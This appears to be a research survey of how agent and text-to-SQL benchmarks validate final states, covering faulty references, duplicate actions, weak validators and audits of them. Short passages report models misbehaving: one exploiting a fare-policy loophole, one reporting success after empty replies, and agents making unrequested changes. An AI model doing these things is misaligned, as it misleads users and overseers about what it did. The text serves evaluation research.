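The customer-service benchmark τ-bench runs a list of annotated actions for each task to produce a goal database, which the agent's final database must match exactly. In an example from Yao and colleagues, a simulated customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves her the most money. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order, and returning the bottle saves the most, so that is the only annotated action. The agent can look up any information and phrase its replies freely, but it has to make exactly this change and tell her how much each option would save.

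This rule is fair only if each task has one acceptable outcome. If the instruction doesn't specify how the customer wants to pay, the simulated customer may choose a credit card in one run and a gift card in the next, and at most one will match the expected final state. Yao and colleagues therefore ran an agent on each draft task, read the conversation, clarified the instruction and repeated the process until they saw no more ambiguity. They also ran each retail task more than 40 times and checked every task that the agent rarely or never solved.

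Trial runs reveal only the outcomes that the trial model reaches. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes a task from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in which a customer with a basic economy ticket wants to change his flights. The airline doesn't allow this for basic economy, and the expected outcome is a refusal. But the policy does allow a change of cabin, so Claude Opus 4.5 upgraded the ticket first and then changed the flights. The benchmark scored this as a failure.

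Anthropic calls the solution legitimate, and the policy permits each step. An airline might still see it as a loophole, and Anthropic acknowledges that finding ways around a constraint could count as gaming the rules in other contexts. The builders could either forbid the solution in the policy or accept its final database as a second correct result.

When an agent should refuse a request, the annotated actions change nothing, so an agent that does nothing also ends up with the right database. Running an empty attempt on every task, as Zhang and colleagues did for *Veritas*, shows which tasks have this weakness.

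The rules for τ²-bench have changed since its release. According to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), the March 2026 version still compares databases on 40 retail tasks, but also gives a language model statements to judge. It also changes the annotated actions or the customer's instructions in some tasks without changing the tasks' identifiers, so scores from different versions aren't comparable. Exact matching remains popular, though. UI-TAU Bench, introduced in *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), uses it for all 1,000 tasks in its full set.

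### Agreement by coincidence

A wrong program can also match the reference by luck. Researchers have studied this most closely in text-to-SQL, where a model turns a question into a database query in SQL. The grader runs the model's query and the reference query on the same database and compares the rows they return. The share of queries that match is called *execution accuracy*. These queries only read data, so the grader compares outputs instead of final states, but its verdict depends on the starting state in the same way.

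Suppose the question is who is over 30. The reference comes first here, and the model's query second:

```sql
SELECT name FROM people WHERE age > 30;
SELECT name FROM people WHERE age >= 30;
```

If Ana is 24, Ben is 35 and Carol is 41, both queries return Ben and Carol. The model's mistake shows only if the database contains someone who is exactly 30, just as confusing 15% with 15 BNB shows only if the balance isn't 100. A missing condition can also go unnoticed. In an example from *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025), a query is supposed to select only employees who earn more than 50,000. If it leaves out that condition, it still passes when everyone it selects earns more than that.

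Two queries are equivalent if they return the same result on every possible database. No algorithm can decide this for all queries, so Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, approximated it with a set of well-chosen databases:

1. They made "neighbours" of the reference query by changing one thing at a time, such as replacing > with >= or 34 with 35. This is the same idea as mutation for test suites.
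2. They generated 1,000 random databases for each set of tables, and included values from the reference query and values close to them.
3. They kept a database if it distinguished the reference from a neighbour that no database kept so far could distinguish.
4. They counted a model's query as correct only if it matched the reference on every database they had kept.

On Spider, a widely used text-to-SQL benchmark, this took an average of 42 databases per query. The benchmark's original database failed to distinguish 5% of the neighbours from the reference. The random databases failed to distinguish less than 1%, and most of those neighbours were equivalent to the reference.

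On average across 21 systems, 6.5% of predictions passed on the original database but failed on the larger set. Zhong and colleagues call this a false positive rate, but it is a share of all predictions rather than of the wrong ones. For a system that gets 60% of the questions right, a 6.5% rate would mean that about 16% of its wrong queries had passed on the original database.

Random databases can break rules that hold in real data. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a basketball table that records both the scores and whether team A won. In a random database, team A can be recorded as the winner with the lower score. A model's query that compares the scores will return a different result from a reference query that reads the recorded winner, although both would be right for any real game. *SQLoom* (2026) starts from the existing database instead. It copies rows and moves values to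 the boundaries in the queries, and keeps the result only if it satisfies the database's formal constraints and the two queries return different results on it. That avoids some impossible data, but it wouldn't prevent the basketball problem unless the database contained a formal rule that the winner has the higher score.

*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) searches directly for a database on which the two queries return different results. The tool translates both queries into logical constraints and uses a solver to look for such a database with at most five rows per table. If the solver finds one, the tool runs both queries on it to confirm the difference. When such a database exists within the tool's limits, the search usually takes a few seconds.

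They applied this to ten systems on the development set of BIRD, another text-to-SQL benchmark. Execution accuracy fell by 10 to 14 points, and the leading system dropped to fourth place. Much of the drop in accuracy was caused by something other than BIRD passing wrong queries.

### When the reference is wrong

Klopfenstein and colleagues examined 50 of the leading system's queries that had passed on BIRD's database but differed from the reference on other databases. Only 26% were wrong, and another 10% answered an ambiguous question. In most of the other cases, the reference was wrong. For example, one question is about the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The reference should exclude two normal values, but part of its condition is missing, so it excludes only one. It still returns the right date of birth on BIRD's database, so a correct query passes there.

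The stricter comparison rejected 207 of this system's 1,094 passing queries. If the 26% holds for all of them, about 54 of the passes, or 5%, were wrong. Most of the other rejections would then penalize the system for a faulty reference or an unclear question. Testing on more databases makes a grader agree more closely with its reference, which improves grading only when the reference is right.

The most thorough recent audit, *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), found errors in 263 of 498 questions (52.8%) in BIRD Mini-Dev, a subset of BIRD's development set, and in 76 of 121 questions (62.8%) in Spider 2.0-Snow. Some reference queries make the same kind of mistake as the query about people over 30. They use SQL's BETWEEN, which includes both endpoints, for questions that exclude them.

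Other counts for BIRD are lower, mostly because they cover different things:

- *NL2SQL-BUGs* (2025) reports 106 faulty reference queries that nobody had identified before, or 6.9% of the development set.
- In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), a language model judged 10.5% of the references wrong.
- For *MCI-SQL* (2026), annotators corrected 412 questions, or about 27%, but kept a reference if their improved version returned the same rows on the test database.

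Jin and colleagues' figure also counts ambiguous questions and errors in the background information given to the model, so it is best read as the share of questions with something wrong rather than the share of wrong verdicts.

To measure the effect on verdicts, Jin and colleagues reviewed a random sample of 100 questions from the full development set and corrected 48. For six of these, they also altered the data so that wrong queries would no longer pass by luck. Then they ran 16 systems on both versions. On average, 16.4 verdicts per system changed from fail to pass and 8.0 from pass to fail. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to joint first, while the previous leader fell to seventh.

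Some of these changes reflect clearer questions, and 100 questions are too few for an exact ranking. But CHESS went from fail to pass on 12 questions where Jin and colleagues corrected only the reference, and on 11 of them its original query already matched the corrected reference.

A reference can also reject a right answer without being exactly wrong. BIRD's rule fails a model that gives names where the reference gives ID numbers, or 0.83 where the reference gives 83%. *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations* (2025) recommends comparing each answer with every acceptable result, which would also solve the problem of the upgraded airline ticket, but somebody has to think of those results beforehand. Sometimes the reference is plainly too narrow, as in an example from *SALUS* (2026) where several accounts meet the condition but the reference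 returns only one.

The expected facts in τ²-bench can be wrong in the same way that a reference query can. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that left the database in the right state but failed because the expected total included flights the customer had asked to cancel.

INTENT2TX's references are safer in one respect, since all of them succeeded on the real chain. The requests are less reliable, because a language model wrote them afterwards. In the trade with the made-up deadline, the user asks for at least 153.71 million units of the token. If the token has the usual 18 decimals, the real transaction's minimum was about 1,537 million. This error does little harm, because a lower minimum doesn't change the outcome of a trade that goes through. But if the same error were in the amount of a payment, every model that did what the request asked would fail.

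A reference run is most useful when the right amounts depend on the starting state but the task leaves little choice about the outcome, as with a trade at the current exchange rate. When a task has several good outcomes, hand-written checks of what the user asked for are usually fairer. These checks are also useful for testing the reference run itself. If the task is to pay Ben 20 tokens, checking that the reference run leaves him with 20 more tokens would expose a bad reference before any model is graded against it.

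Disagreement between models and the reference is another sign that the reference may be wrong. Klopfenstein and colleagues tested ten systems on BIRD and found 36 questions that all ten passed on the original database but where they differed from the reference on another database. The reference was faulty on 31 of these questions, and the systems were wrong on only two. This method can't find mistakes that the models share with the annotators. In the study by Jin and colleagues, one system passed two questions because its queries left out the same keyword as the reference queries, so both counted duplicates.

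## Checking that nothing else changed

Comparing an attempt with a reference run covers the frame condition only if it compares the whole state, and hand-written validators usually read much less than that. In one Agent-Diff task, Pysklo and colleagues give the agent two copies of a file about Argentina's 2001 economic crisis. The agent should delete the misfiled copy and tag the other. If a validator checked only for those two changes, an agent that also deleted every unrelated file in the folder would pass. The script that pays Ben twice would also pass if the validator only looked for a payment of the right amount.

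Adding a check for each of the other files would require a list as long as the data. Abrich traces this problem to *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969). To prove in logic that one person could phone another, McCarthy and Hayes had to add the assumption that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. With $n$ actions and $m$ facts that could change, they might have needed $mn$ such assumptions.

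*On the Frame Problem in Procedure Specifications* (Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter, 1995) proposes specifications that list what could explain each kind of change, rather than everything that must stay the same. Anything without a listed explanation for changing must stay as it was. A validator can apply the same rule if it can detect every change.

### Every change needs an explanation

Agent-Diff can detect every change to its databases because it copies all the tables before and after the run. Its grader then applies what Pysklo and colleagues call a closed-world invariant. The agent fails the task unless every record it added, deleted or modified matches one of the task's assertions or differs only in fields that the grader is set to ignore for that task, such as the time of the last update.

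*Evaluation DSL*, a page of Agent-Diff's documentation, gives the format for its assertions. Each assertion specifies a type of change, a table and a description of the record, and can include the expected number of matching records. The assertions cover changes rather than steps, so the agent can reach the result by any method.

Suppose a script pays Ben his 20 dollars and then, in a misguided attempt to tidy up, deletes an old payment from Carol to Ana. The accounts table changes like this:

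| ID | Owner | Balance before | Balance after | Last updated, before | Last updated, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | 100 | 80 | 09:00 | 14:02 |
| 2 | Ben | 5 | 25 | 09:00 | 14:02 |
| 3 | Carol | 40 | 40 | 09:00 | 09:00 |

And the payments table like this:

| ID | From | To | Amount | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Carol | Ana | 15 | Present | Missing |
| 12 | Ana | Ben | 20 | Missing | Present |

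The grader finds one added record (payment 12), one deleted record (payment 11) and two modified ones (accounts 1 and 2). The task's author has written three assertions:

```json
{
  "strict": true,
  "assertions": [
    {"diff_type": "added", "entity": "payments",
     "where": {"from": {"eq": "Ana"}, "to": {"eq": "Ben"}, "amount": {"eq": 20}},
     "expected_count": 1},
    {"diff_type": "changed", "entity": "accounts",
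     "where": {"owner": {"eq": "Ana"}},
     "expected_changes": {"balance": {"to": {"eq": 80}}}},
    {"diff_type": "changed", "entity": "accounts",
     "where": {"owner": {"eq": "Ben"}},
     "expected_changes": {"balance": {"to": {"eq": 25}}}}
  ]
}
```

All three assertions hold, and the author has told the grader to ignore the update times. But no assertion covers the deletion of payment 11, so the attempt fails. Nobody had to anticipate that a script might delete old payments. A script that changed Ben's postal address would fail under the same rule.

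The rule wouldn't necessarily catch a second payment to Ben, because both payments fit the description in the first assertion and neither looks unexplained. The attempt fails because the assertion requires exactly one match and there are two. In this ledger the balances would also be wrong, but a duplicate message or calendar event has no balance to check. Specifying the expected count is optional in Agent-Diff's format, so an author who forgets it may let duplicates through.

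The documentation also describes the "strict" setting more narrowly than the paper describes the invariant. It mentions unexpected changes to the fields of a modified record, but not records that appear or disappear. Anyone who reuses the format should test whether the grader detects an unexpected deletion.

Each task earns points as well as a verdict. If $A$ is the task's set of assertions, the points are

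$$s = \text{clean} \times \sum_{a \in A} \text{sat}(a),$$

where $\text{sat}(a)$ is 1 if assertion $a$ holds and 0 if it doesn't, and "clean" is 1 if there are no unexplained changes and 0 otherwise. The script that deleted payment 11 therefore gets 0 out of 3. An agent that does half the work and touches nothing else scores more than one that does everything and makes a single stray change. EVM-QuestBench is at the other extreme, since a model there could send unrelated tokens to a stranger and still get 75 out of 100.

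### What Agent-Diff found

The benchmark has 224 tasks: 60 in Google Calendar, 59 in Slack, 57 in Linear and 48 in Box. The shortest possible solution takes between 1 and 24 calls to the service, with an average of 5.3. About a quarter of the tasks involve deleting something. In two thirds of the tasks, the agent has to look up which file, channel or event the user means.

Pysklo and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro write the instructions and assertions, and often the starting data, for tasks built around randomly selected functions of each service. People then checked that every task was feasible and made some instructions vaguer. In the main comparison, the nine models under test got only the service's name and web address, without documentation. Each model attempted every task three times.

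| Model | Score (share of points) | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88.1 | 76% |
| Devstral-2512 | 86.0 | 74% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 79.2 | 65% |
| Kimi-K2-0905 | 75.4 | 64% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 74.9 | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.8 | 67% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 68.5 | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.3 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 38.0 | 29% |

Devstral-2512 comes second here despite its trouble with EVM-QuestBench's module format, probably because Agent-Diff requires only shell commands. The order of Qwen and Kimi is doubtful. Kimi scored higher than Qwen on three of the four services and 1.9 points lower on Box, yet its published overall score is 3.8 points lower. No weighting of the services could produce that gap, so at least one of the published figures is wrong.

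The models passed 7 percentage points more tasks on average when they also got the documentation for the service they were using. The benefit was largest for Hubs, a Box feature that developers have only been able to use from code since July 2025, after most of the models' training data ended. Scores rose by 19.0 points on Hub tasks and by 3.4 on other Box tasks. Without documentation, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to organize files with an older feature, got empty replies and reported success anyway.

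The closed-world rule is the benchmark's most distinctive feature, but the main results can't show how much it lowered the scores, because they don't separate attempts that left work undone from attempts that broke something else.

Agent-Diff isn't the only benchmark that checks for unintended changes. τ-bench seems to do so too, since any stray change would break the exact match it requires with the goal database. Pysklo and colleagues therefore seem to be mistaken when they write that τ-bench checks only the target state and not whether unrelated data changed. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) grades all 507 of its business tasks by comparing the whole final database with an expected one and listing the fields that differ. Separate checks cover requirements that leave no trace in the data.

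Comparing whole databases removes the risk that an author forgets to check a count. Assertions are more flexible, which helps when a task has several good outcomes. They can accept any message that contains a certain phrase, or anywhere from one to three new records.

### The fourth payment request

AppWorld's tests are also hand-written assertions, and they include checks for collateral damage. Abrich describes the tests for a task in which the agent uses the payment app Venmo to request money from coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The reference solution sends three requests. Besides the agent's answer, the tests check which tables changed, whether the agent edited or deleted any existing request, and whether each new request matches the share that the coworker owes.

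An agent that deleted an old request would fail these tests, and so would one that changed a table unrelated to the task. But an agent that sends the last request twice passes. It is supposed to add records to the table of requests, and it hasn't touched any old ones. The matching step doesn't reveal the extra request either, because it uses a Python dictionary, which keeps only one entry per name. A simplified version looks like this:

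```python
sent = [("Ben", 20), ("Carol", 20), ("Dan", 20), ("Dan", 20)]
dict(sent) == {"Ben": 20, "Carol": 20, "Dan": 20}    # True
```

Abrich found the same gap in a task about adding songs to a queue. The task's tests compare sets of songs, and a set also drops duplicates.

Agents do repeat this kind of call. In the runs that AppWorld's developers released in 2024, 249 attempts created a payment request, and 29 of them made the same request call twice. In six of those, the database ended up with two identical requests. All 29 failed, nine of them at least partly because a test specific to their task required exactly one new request. So none of these runs passed undeservedly, although they come from different tasks than the ones Abrich examined. Retries are probably a common cause of duplicates, because an agent that gets no answer to its first call can't tell whether the call worked.

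A missing count also matters for training. At least three published reinforcement-learning methods train on a set of 90 AppWorld tasks that includes all three versions of the dinner task, and they calculate the reward from the test results. A run with a duplicate request gets the same reward as a correct one, so training wouldn't encourage or discourage duplicates.

### Planting mistakes in a correct run

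*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), a study of τ-bench's grader, explains that gaps like this survive because every test run relies on the grader without testing it. It adds that graders can have side effects. For example, a grader that replays the reference solution on a live database can give the right verdict but leave the data in an unexpected state. Mutation testing can expose weak validators as it does weak test suites. Instead of introducing errors into a correct program, the tester introduces them into a correct run and checks whether the validator rejects the result.

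Abrich audited 48 AppWorld tasks, which are three versions each of 16 templates, and 39 tasks in a second benchmark, WorkArena. The procedure was roughly this:

1. Run the reference solution from a fresh starting state and make sure the validator passes it.
2. Make one change to the solution by hand, such as leaving out the last step or repeating it, and run the result through the benchmark's normal actions.
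3. Inspect the final state with separate code.
4. Run the validator. A pass counts as a false positive only if the separate inspection has confirmed the damage.

The third step is necessary because some mistakes don't change the end result. For example, if an agent likes the same song twice, there is still only one like. In AppWorld, the inspection compares the number of writes to each table with the number in the correct run.

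| What Abrich planted | AppWorld | WorkArena |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong work | 168 of 168 rejected | 84 of 93 rejected, the other 9 harmless |
| An unrequested change | 9 of 48 rejected, 6 confirmed false positives, 33 unconfirmed | 0 of 36 rejected, 36 confirmed false positives |
| The correct run of a nearly identical task | 43 of 43 rejected | 75 of 75 rejected |

In AppWorld, the unrequested change was always a repeat of the last write. In the 33 unconfirmed cases, the repeat added no further write, so the tests probably had nothing to catch. Repeating the last step has a further effect in only five of the 16 templates. The tests rejected the duplicate in three of them, which involve sending a text message, making a payment and compressing a folder. They accepted it in the other two, the dinner and song-queue templates. With three versions of each, that makes six false positives.

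To catch duplicates, Abrich added one assertion to a copy of each template's tests. The dinner task now requires exactly one new request per coworker who still owes money, and the song task requires the queue to grow by exactly the number of songs requested. In the simplified code above, the equivalent check would be `len(sent) == 3`. The new tests rejected all six duplicates and passed all six correct runs. AppWorld's guide for task authors already recommends such counts.

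The patched tests also passed all 13 earlier agent runs that the original tests had passed. In one of those runs, the agent added songs to the queue but also started playing music, which nobody had asked for. Both versions of the tests missed this. A closed-world rule would have caught the music as well as the problem that the count catches.

### A warning flag that disappears

WorkArena has agents work in a web browser on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use for IT requests and similar work. WorkArena's form validator reads the requested fields from the saved record. To detect changes to other fields, it relies on a script in the web page that sets a flag if the agent changes one, and it fails any attempt with the flag set. But submitting the form loads a new page, which usually clears the flag.

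Abrich had the reference solution fill in one extra field and called the validator once after submission. All 36 edited runs that could be checked passed, and ServiceNow's records showed the extra value each time. Those runs cover 12 fields on two kinds of form. Another 48 planned comparisons gave no result, 27 because WorkArena kept generating new serial numbers for hardware forms and 21 because the extra field was hidden or locked. Dong and colleagues reviewed only WorkArena's fail verdicts, so they couldn't have found this problem.

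The software that runs WorkArena calls the validator after each of the agent's steps, and one step can include both filling in the last field and submitting the form. Abrich therefore also tested the 12 fields with a check after every entry:

| Extra field | When the run filled it | Runs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | First | 12 | Fail |
| Drop-down list | Last | 4 | Fail |
| Text, or a link to another record | Last | 8 | Pass |

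The pattern probably arises because browsers report a choice from a drop-down list at once, but a change to a text field only when the cursor leaves it. If the text field is the last one, the cursor leaves it when the agent clicks the submit button, and the page disappears before the validator can read the flag. Abrich's readings of the flag just before submission fit this account. A copy of the validator that stores the flag outside the page rejected all 12 edited runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

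A similar weakness may exist elsewhere in WorkArena. In July 2026, a user who had read the code reported that the validator for deleting a record would accept an agent that also deletes unrelated records.

### How far the audit reaches

Neither benchmark passed any run in which Abrich had confirmed missing or wrong work. WorkArena passed nine runs that had left out a field, but these omissions were harmless because the field's default value was already correct. The hardest test was probably a correct run of a task that differed in one detail, such as the amount or the recipient. Both benchmarks rejected all 118 of those runs.

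Validators may be good at checking postconditions and bad at checking frame conditions, but Abrich wrote the edits after reading the validators' code, so the contrast partly reflects what Abrich chose to test. Abrich warns that the counts don't measure how often these errors occur in practice. Six false positives in AppWorld are also closer to two independent findings than to six, because in 107 of 109 groups of runs with the same template and the same edit, every run got the same verdict.

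A bug in an earlier version of Abrich's software overwrote the serial number that WorkArena's validator expected, and Abrich initially counted nine of the affected runs in the audit as confirmed false positives. The published figures exclude them. Abrich founded a company that makes tools for checking automated actions, but the evidence is public, so anyone can recalculate the counts.

According to Abrich, a second study based on the same idea, Sun (2026), took snapshots of valid final states from τ²-bench, ToolSandbox and AppWorld, altered them directly and ran the official graders on the results. The graders rejected 100 of 110 harmful alterations. The ten they missed were all collateral changes in ToolSandbox.

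ToolSandbox grades by milestones, according to *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026). A grader that looks for required milestones could easily miss extra changes, whereas comparing whole databases, as τ²-bench did, is less likely to miss them. The study doesn't show that AppWorld catches such changes, because none of the collateral alterations applied to the AppWorld tasks in the sample.

Altering a snapshot takes less work than altering a run, and it tests the grader in isolation. But it can produce states that no agent could reach through the app. It would also have missed the problem with WorkArena's flag, where the saved record was wrong and the evidence was in the browser.

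### Who decides which changes count

Every false positive that Abrich confirmed was an unrequested change. Abrich therefore suggests replacing the separate counts for each template with a single check for all tasks that compares the whole final state with the expected one. Some correct attempts will fail this check unless somebody works out in advance which differences are acceptable.

Some of those differences come from the environment. Suppose Ana's payment app adds everyone she pays to a list of recent contacts. Every correct script will then add a record that nobody requested, and a strict grader will fail every one of those scripts. Running the reference solution before testing any model would reveal this. The author can add an assertion for the new contact or set the grader to ignore it. Ignoring it is riskier, because if the grader ignores the whole contacts table, a script can delete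 Carol from it and still pass.

Other differences come from the agent, and people can reasonably disagree about whether these should count as violations. *Task Success Is Not Enough* introduces SABENCH, a set of 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In one task, the agent has to reply to a customer about an outage that also has an internal ticket. If the agent replies and then adds a comment to the ticket, SABENCH counts the comment as a violation, although some managers would appreciate an employee doing the same.

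SABENCH makes the decision explicit. Each task has a list of permitted changes, $A_{\text{explicit}}$, and a short list of bookkeeping exceptions, $A_{\text{implicit}}$. If $W$ is the set of changes that the agent successfully made, the violations are

$$W \setminus (A_{\text{explicit}} \cup A_{\text{implicit}}).$$

Eleven models attempted every task once, and 15.2% of the 2,211 runs contained a violation. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Among runs that achieved the user's goal it was 12.8%, but this figure is inflated by 45 tasks in which the request is ambiguous, for instance because two emails fit the description, and the agent is supposed to ask before acting. These tasks have no goal conditions, so every attempt counts as achieving the goal, and they account for about three quarters of the violations in "successful" runs. On the other 156 tasks,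 4.1% of successful runs contained a violation, which is a better estimate of how often an agent completes a task but also does something it shouldn't.

The definition of a violation matters about as much. If only changes visible outside the organization count, the overall rate drops from 15.2% to 7.6%. Three people who hadn't worked on SABENCH also judged a sample of the changes without knowing its verdicts. They agreed with it on 72 of the 78 changes where they reached a clear majority. They had no majority on some others, and they thought only 10 of 13 supposedly ambiguous requests needed a clarifying question.

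Leaving these decisions to a language model doesn't look promising yet. Abrich cites a test in which models reviewed recordings of agents at work. The best performer, GPT-5.5, identified the problem in only 24.1% of 232 runs with harmful side effects.

SABENCH builds its list of changes from the agent's actions instead of from two snapshots, so it catches changes that the agent completely reverses, which Agent-Diff's method can't. For example, an agent might post Ana's salary in the wrong Slack channel and delete the message a minute later. If the deletion removes the message from the database, the tables before and after are identical, even though her colleagues have read the message. A log of the agent's actions contains both the post and the deletion.

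It also seems sensible to report violations separately, as SABENCH does, instead of turning each one into a fail. Under Agent-Diff's rule, a stray "like" lowers the score as much as a deleted folder, and the final score doesn't show which happened. Separate figures also help in judging safeguards. When three models had to follow a policy of asking for confirmation, their violations fell by 52 to 71%, but the share of goals they achieved dropped by 13 to 17 points. A benchmark that measured only goals would have missed the fall in violations and made the safeguard look harmful.

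## How often state validators are wrong, and how auditors find out

Abrich mostly tested whether validators accept bad runs. A fuller audit also tests whether they reject good ones and examines attempts that agents made on their own.

### Attempts with a known answer

Suppose the task is again to pay Ben 20 dollars. An auditor might try these four attempts:

| Attempt | Example | Right verdict | What the wrong verdict reveals |
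|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | The benchmark's own script | Pass | The environment or the validator is broken |
| No action | An empty script | Fail | The starting state already satisfies the checks |
| Near-miss | A script that pays Ben 21 dollars | Fail | A check is missing or too loose |
| Valid alternative | A script that pays Ben through a different function | Pass | The validator accepts only one route |

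Auditors have to run the reference solution first, because the other verdicts mean little if it fails. When Zhang and colleagues audited Terminal-Bench 4.0 for *Veritas*, the reference solution failed the tests on 22 of 66 tasks, its runs produced no verdict on ten more, and it couldn't start on one because the environment didn't build. They attributed these problems to their own set-up and dropped all 33 tasks. That rule is reasonable, but it could also hide a few genuine faults.

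Near-misses also need checking, because a damaged solution may still be correct. Zhang and colleagues truncated or corrupted the reference solutions for the remaining 33 tasks, and the official tests passed 44 of the 133 damaged solutions. Of those 44, 15 had exactly the same effect as the reference, for instance because the cut had only removed a printed message, and a manual review found that another 19 still met every requirement. The other ten, spread across six tasks, were false positives.

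Valid alternatives are the hardest to build. In τ²-bench, Zhang and colleagues made them by adding something harmless to the reference solution, such as an extra call that only reads data. No task rejected one, but an extra read is unlikely to affect a comparison of databases. Upgrading the customer first so that his flights could be changed, as Claude Opus 4.5 did in the task it failed, is a much tougher test. *EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark for engineering software, used 85 alternative solutions or designs, and the expected results were decided before the validators were run. All 85 passed, as did 96 reference solutions, while 21 empty submissions failed. The validators had already been repaired by then, so these results don't show how many were wrong to begin with.

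*Screen2Bench* (2026) automates most of this for browser tasks. Its test program leaves out each action of the reference run in turn, picks the wrong option from a menu, types different text, and checks that the validator rejects the result. It also submits the final state of every other task, and it reorders independent clicks to check that a correct variation passes. Of 24 tasks in a baseline set, 17 failed at least one part of the test. Some parts concern the task file or the reset, so the 17 tasks may not all have had bad validators.

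### Full marks for an empty run

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, reports the best-known result from an agent that does nothing. An agent that returned empty replies passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. The many requests that the airline should refuse raised the empty agent's score.

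The changes of March 2026 may help on some retail tasks, where a language model could now detect that an agent said nothing. But later in the year, Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in the airline tasks of τ²-bench. An empty run passes the database comparison on 24 of the 50 tasks. One of the 24 also requires certain information in the agent's messages, and an empty run gets full marks on the other 23. Doing nothing would therefore earn at least 46%, more than it earned on the original benchmark.

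These verdicts are harmless when an agent reads the policy and refuses, but they are false positives when the agent crashes or never looks anything up.

Zhang and colleagues also made near-misses for each task by removing a step from the reference solution or changing a value to a neighbouring one. On 33 further tasks, the validator rejected the empty run but passed at least one near-miss. On average it rejected only 53% of a task's near-misses. Together with the 24 airline tasks, 57 of 146 airline and banking tasks (39%) had a weak validator.

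For another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, the same team had a language model read the validators' code and report suspected defects. It reported 723, and a second model, instructed to reject anything doubtful, kept 158. The team then ran counterexamples for 70 of these, which confirmed 36 defects and refuted two. Nearly all the rest were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't get full marks. The confirmed defects affect 27 of 82 tasks. One validator compares five totals for a set of transactions but never checks which customer each transaction belongs to, so a solution that assigns them all to "unknown customer" gets full marks. Another looks for certain patterns in the text of an analysis script and passes a solution whose survival times are random numbers.

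Sometimes the error is a single wrong constant. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes a scheduling task in WorkArena++, a harder version of WorkArena, where the gap between consecutive requests must be at most one hour, but the validator allows 24 hours. The validator still passes the correct schedule, so running the reference solution would never have exposed the mistake.

### Judging real attempts again

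Auditors have to judge real attempts to find out how often validators err in practice. In the July 2026 audit by Dong and colleagues, two language models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, judged each of the 150 recorded failures from its actions and screenshots. The models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure on 74. Two groups of people then labelled those 74, and another 30 on which the models had agreed, without seeing the models' answers. Only the two models judged the remaining 46.

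| Benchmark | Fails reviewed | False negatives | Broken tasks | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

Only OSWorld and WorkArena grade purely by inspecting state. WebArena and VisualWebArena, which use copies of websites, check both the site and the agent's answer, while AssistantBench compares the answer an agent finds on the open web with a reference answer. WebArena failed an agent that had correctly listed five book recommendations, because its text matching was too strict. AssistantBench's five wrong verdicts came from search engines that weren't working and from CAPTCHAs.

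Of the two pure state validators, OSWorld's was wrong in 10 of its 57 fails (17.5%) and WorkArena's in none of its 24. If ten errors fell at random among those 81 attempts, all ten would land in OSWorld only about 2% of the time, so the difference is probably real. It also makes sense, because a ServiceNow form has one right value for each requested field, while a desktop task often has several good solutions, and OSWorld's scripts missed some of them. But even if 10% of WorkArena's fails were wrong, a sample of 24 would still contain no errors about one time in twelve.

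The overall figure of 15.3% has a 95% interval of 10.4 to 22.0%, which accounts for sampling error but not for disagreement about what counts as wrong. On the 104 attempts that people reviewed, one language model marked 7.7% of the verdicts as wrong, while one group of people marked 20.2% as wrong. The two models also found fewer false negatives without screenshots (8 and 6) than with them (14 and 10).

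WorkArena's clean record applies only to fails, since its form validator was lenient with Abrich's extra fields. Ordinary runs give a third view. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) collected expert labels for web agents' attempts, and *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) lists how the benchmarks' own graders compared with them:

| Benchmark | Passes that were right | Correct attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
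| WorkArena | 100% | 91.9% |
| WebArena | 79.0% | 53.8% |
| WorkArena++ | 83.3% | 38.5% |

So WorkArena gave no undeserved passes in this sample, although there were only about 34 passes in all, judging by the percentages. Perhaps agents rarely fill in fields that nobody mentioned. The labels may also be part of the reason. AgentRewardBench records side effects separately from success, so an attempt that did the task and also changed something else could count as correct.

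Reviewing only failures can raise scores but not lower them. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) has careful rules for such reviews. Reviewers change a fail to a pass only if the evidence shows that the agent met the requirements, and the agent's own recollection doesn't count as evidence. Both the original and the corrected scores remain available. But a benchmark can also pass runs that should fail. Zhu and colleagues had found that faults in WebArena's text matching inflated scores by 5.2%, and a reviewer who checks only failures will miss errors of this kind.

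### Tools that don't do what they report

All these probes rely on the environment working. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested that assumption in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* by comparing the tools in four benchmarks with the tools' descriptions. They ran many of the tools and inspected the state before and after each call.

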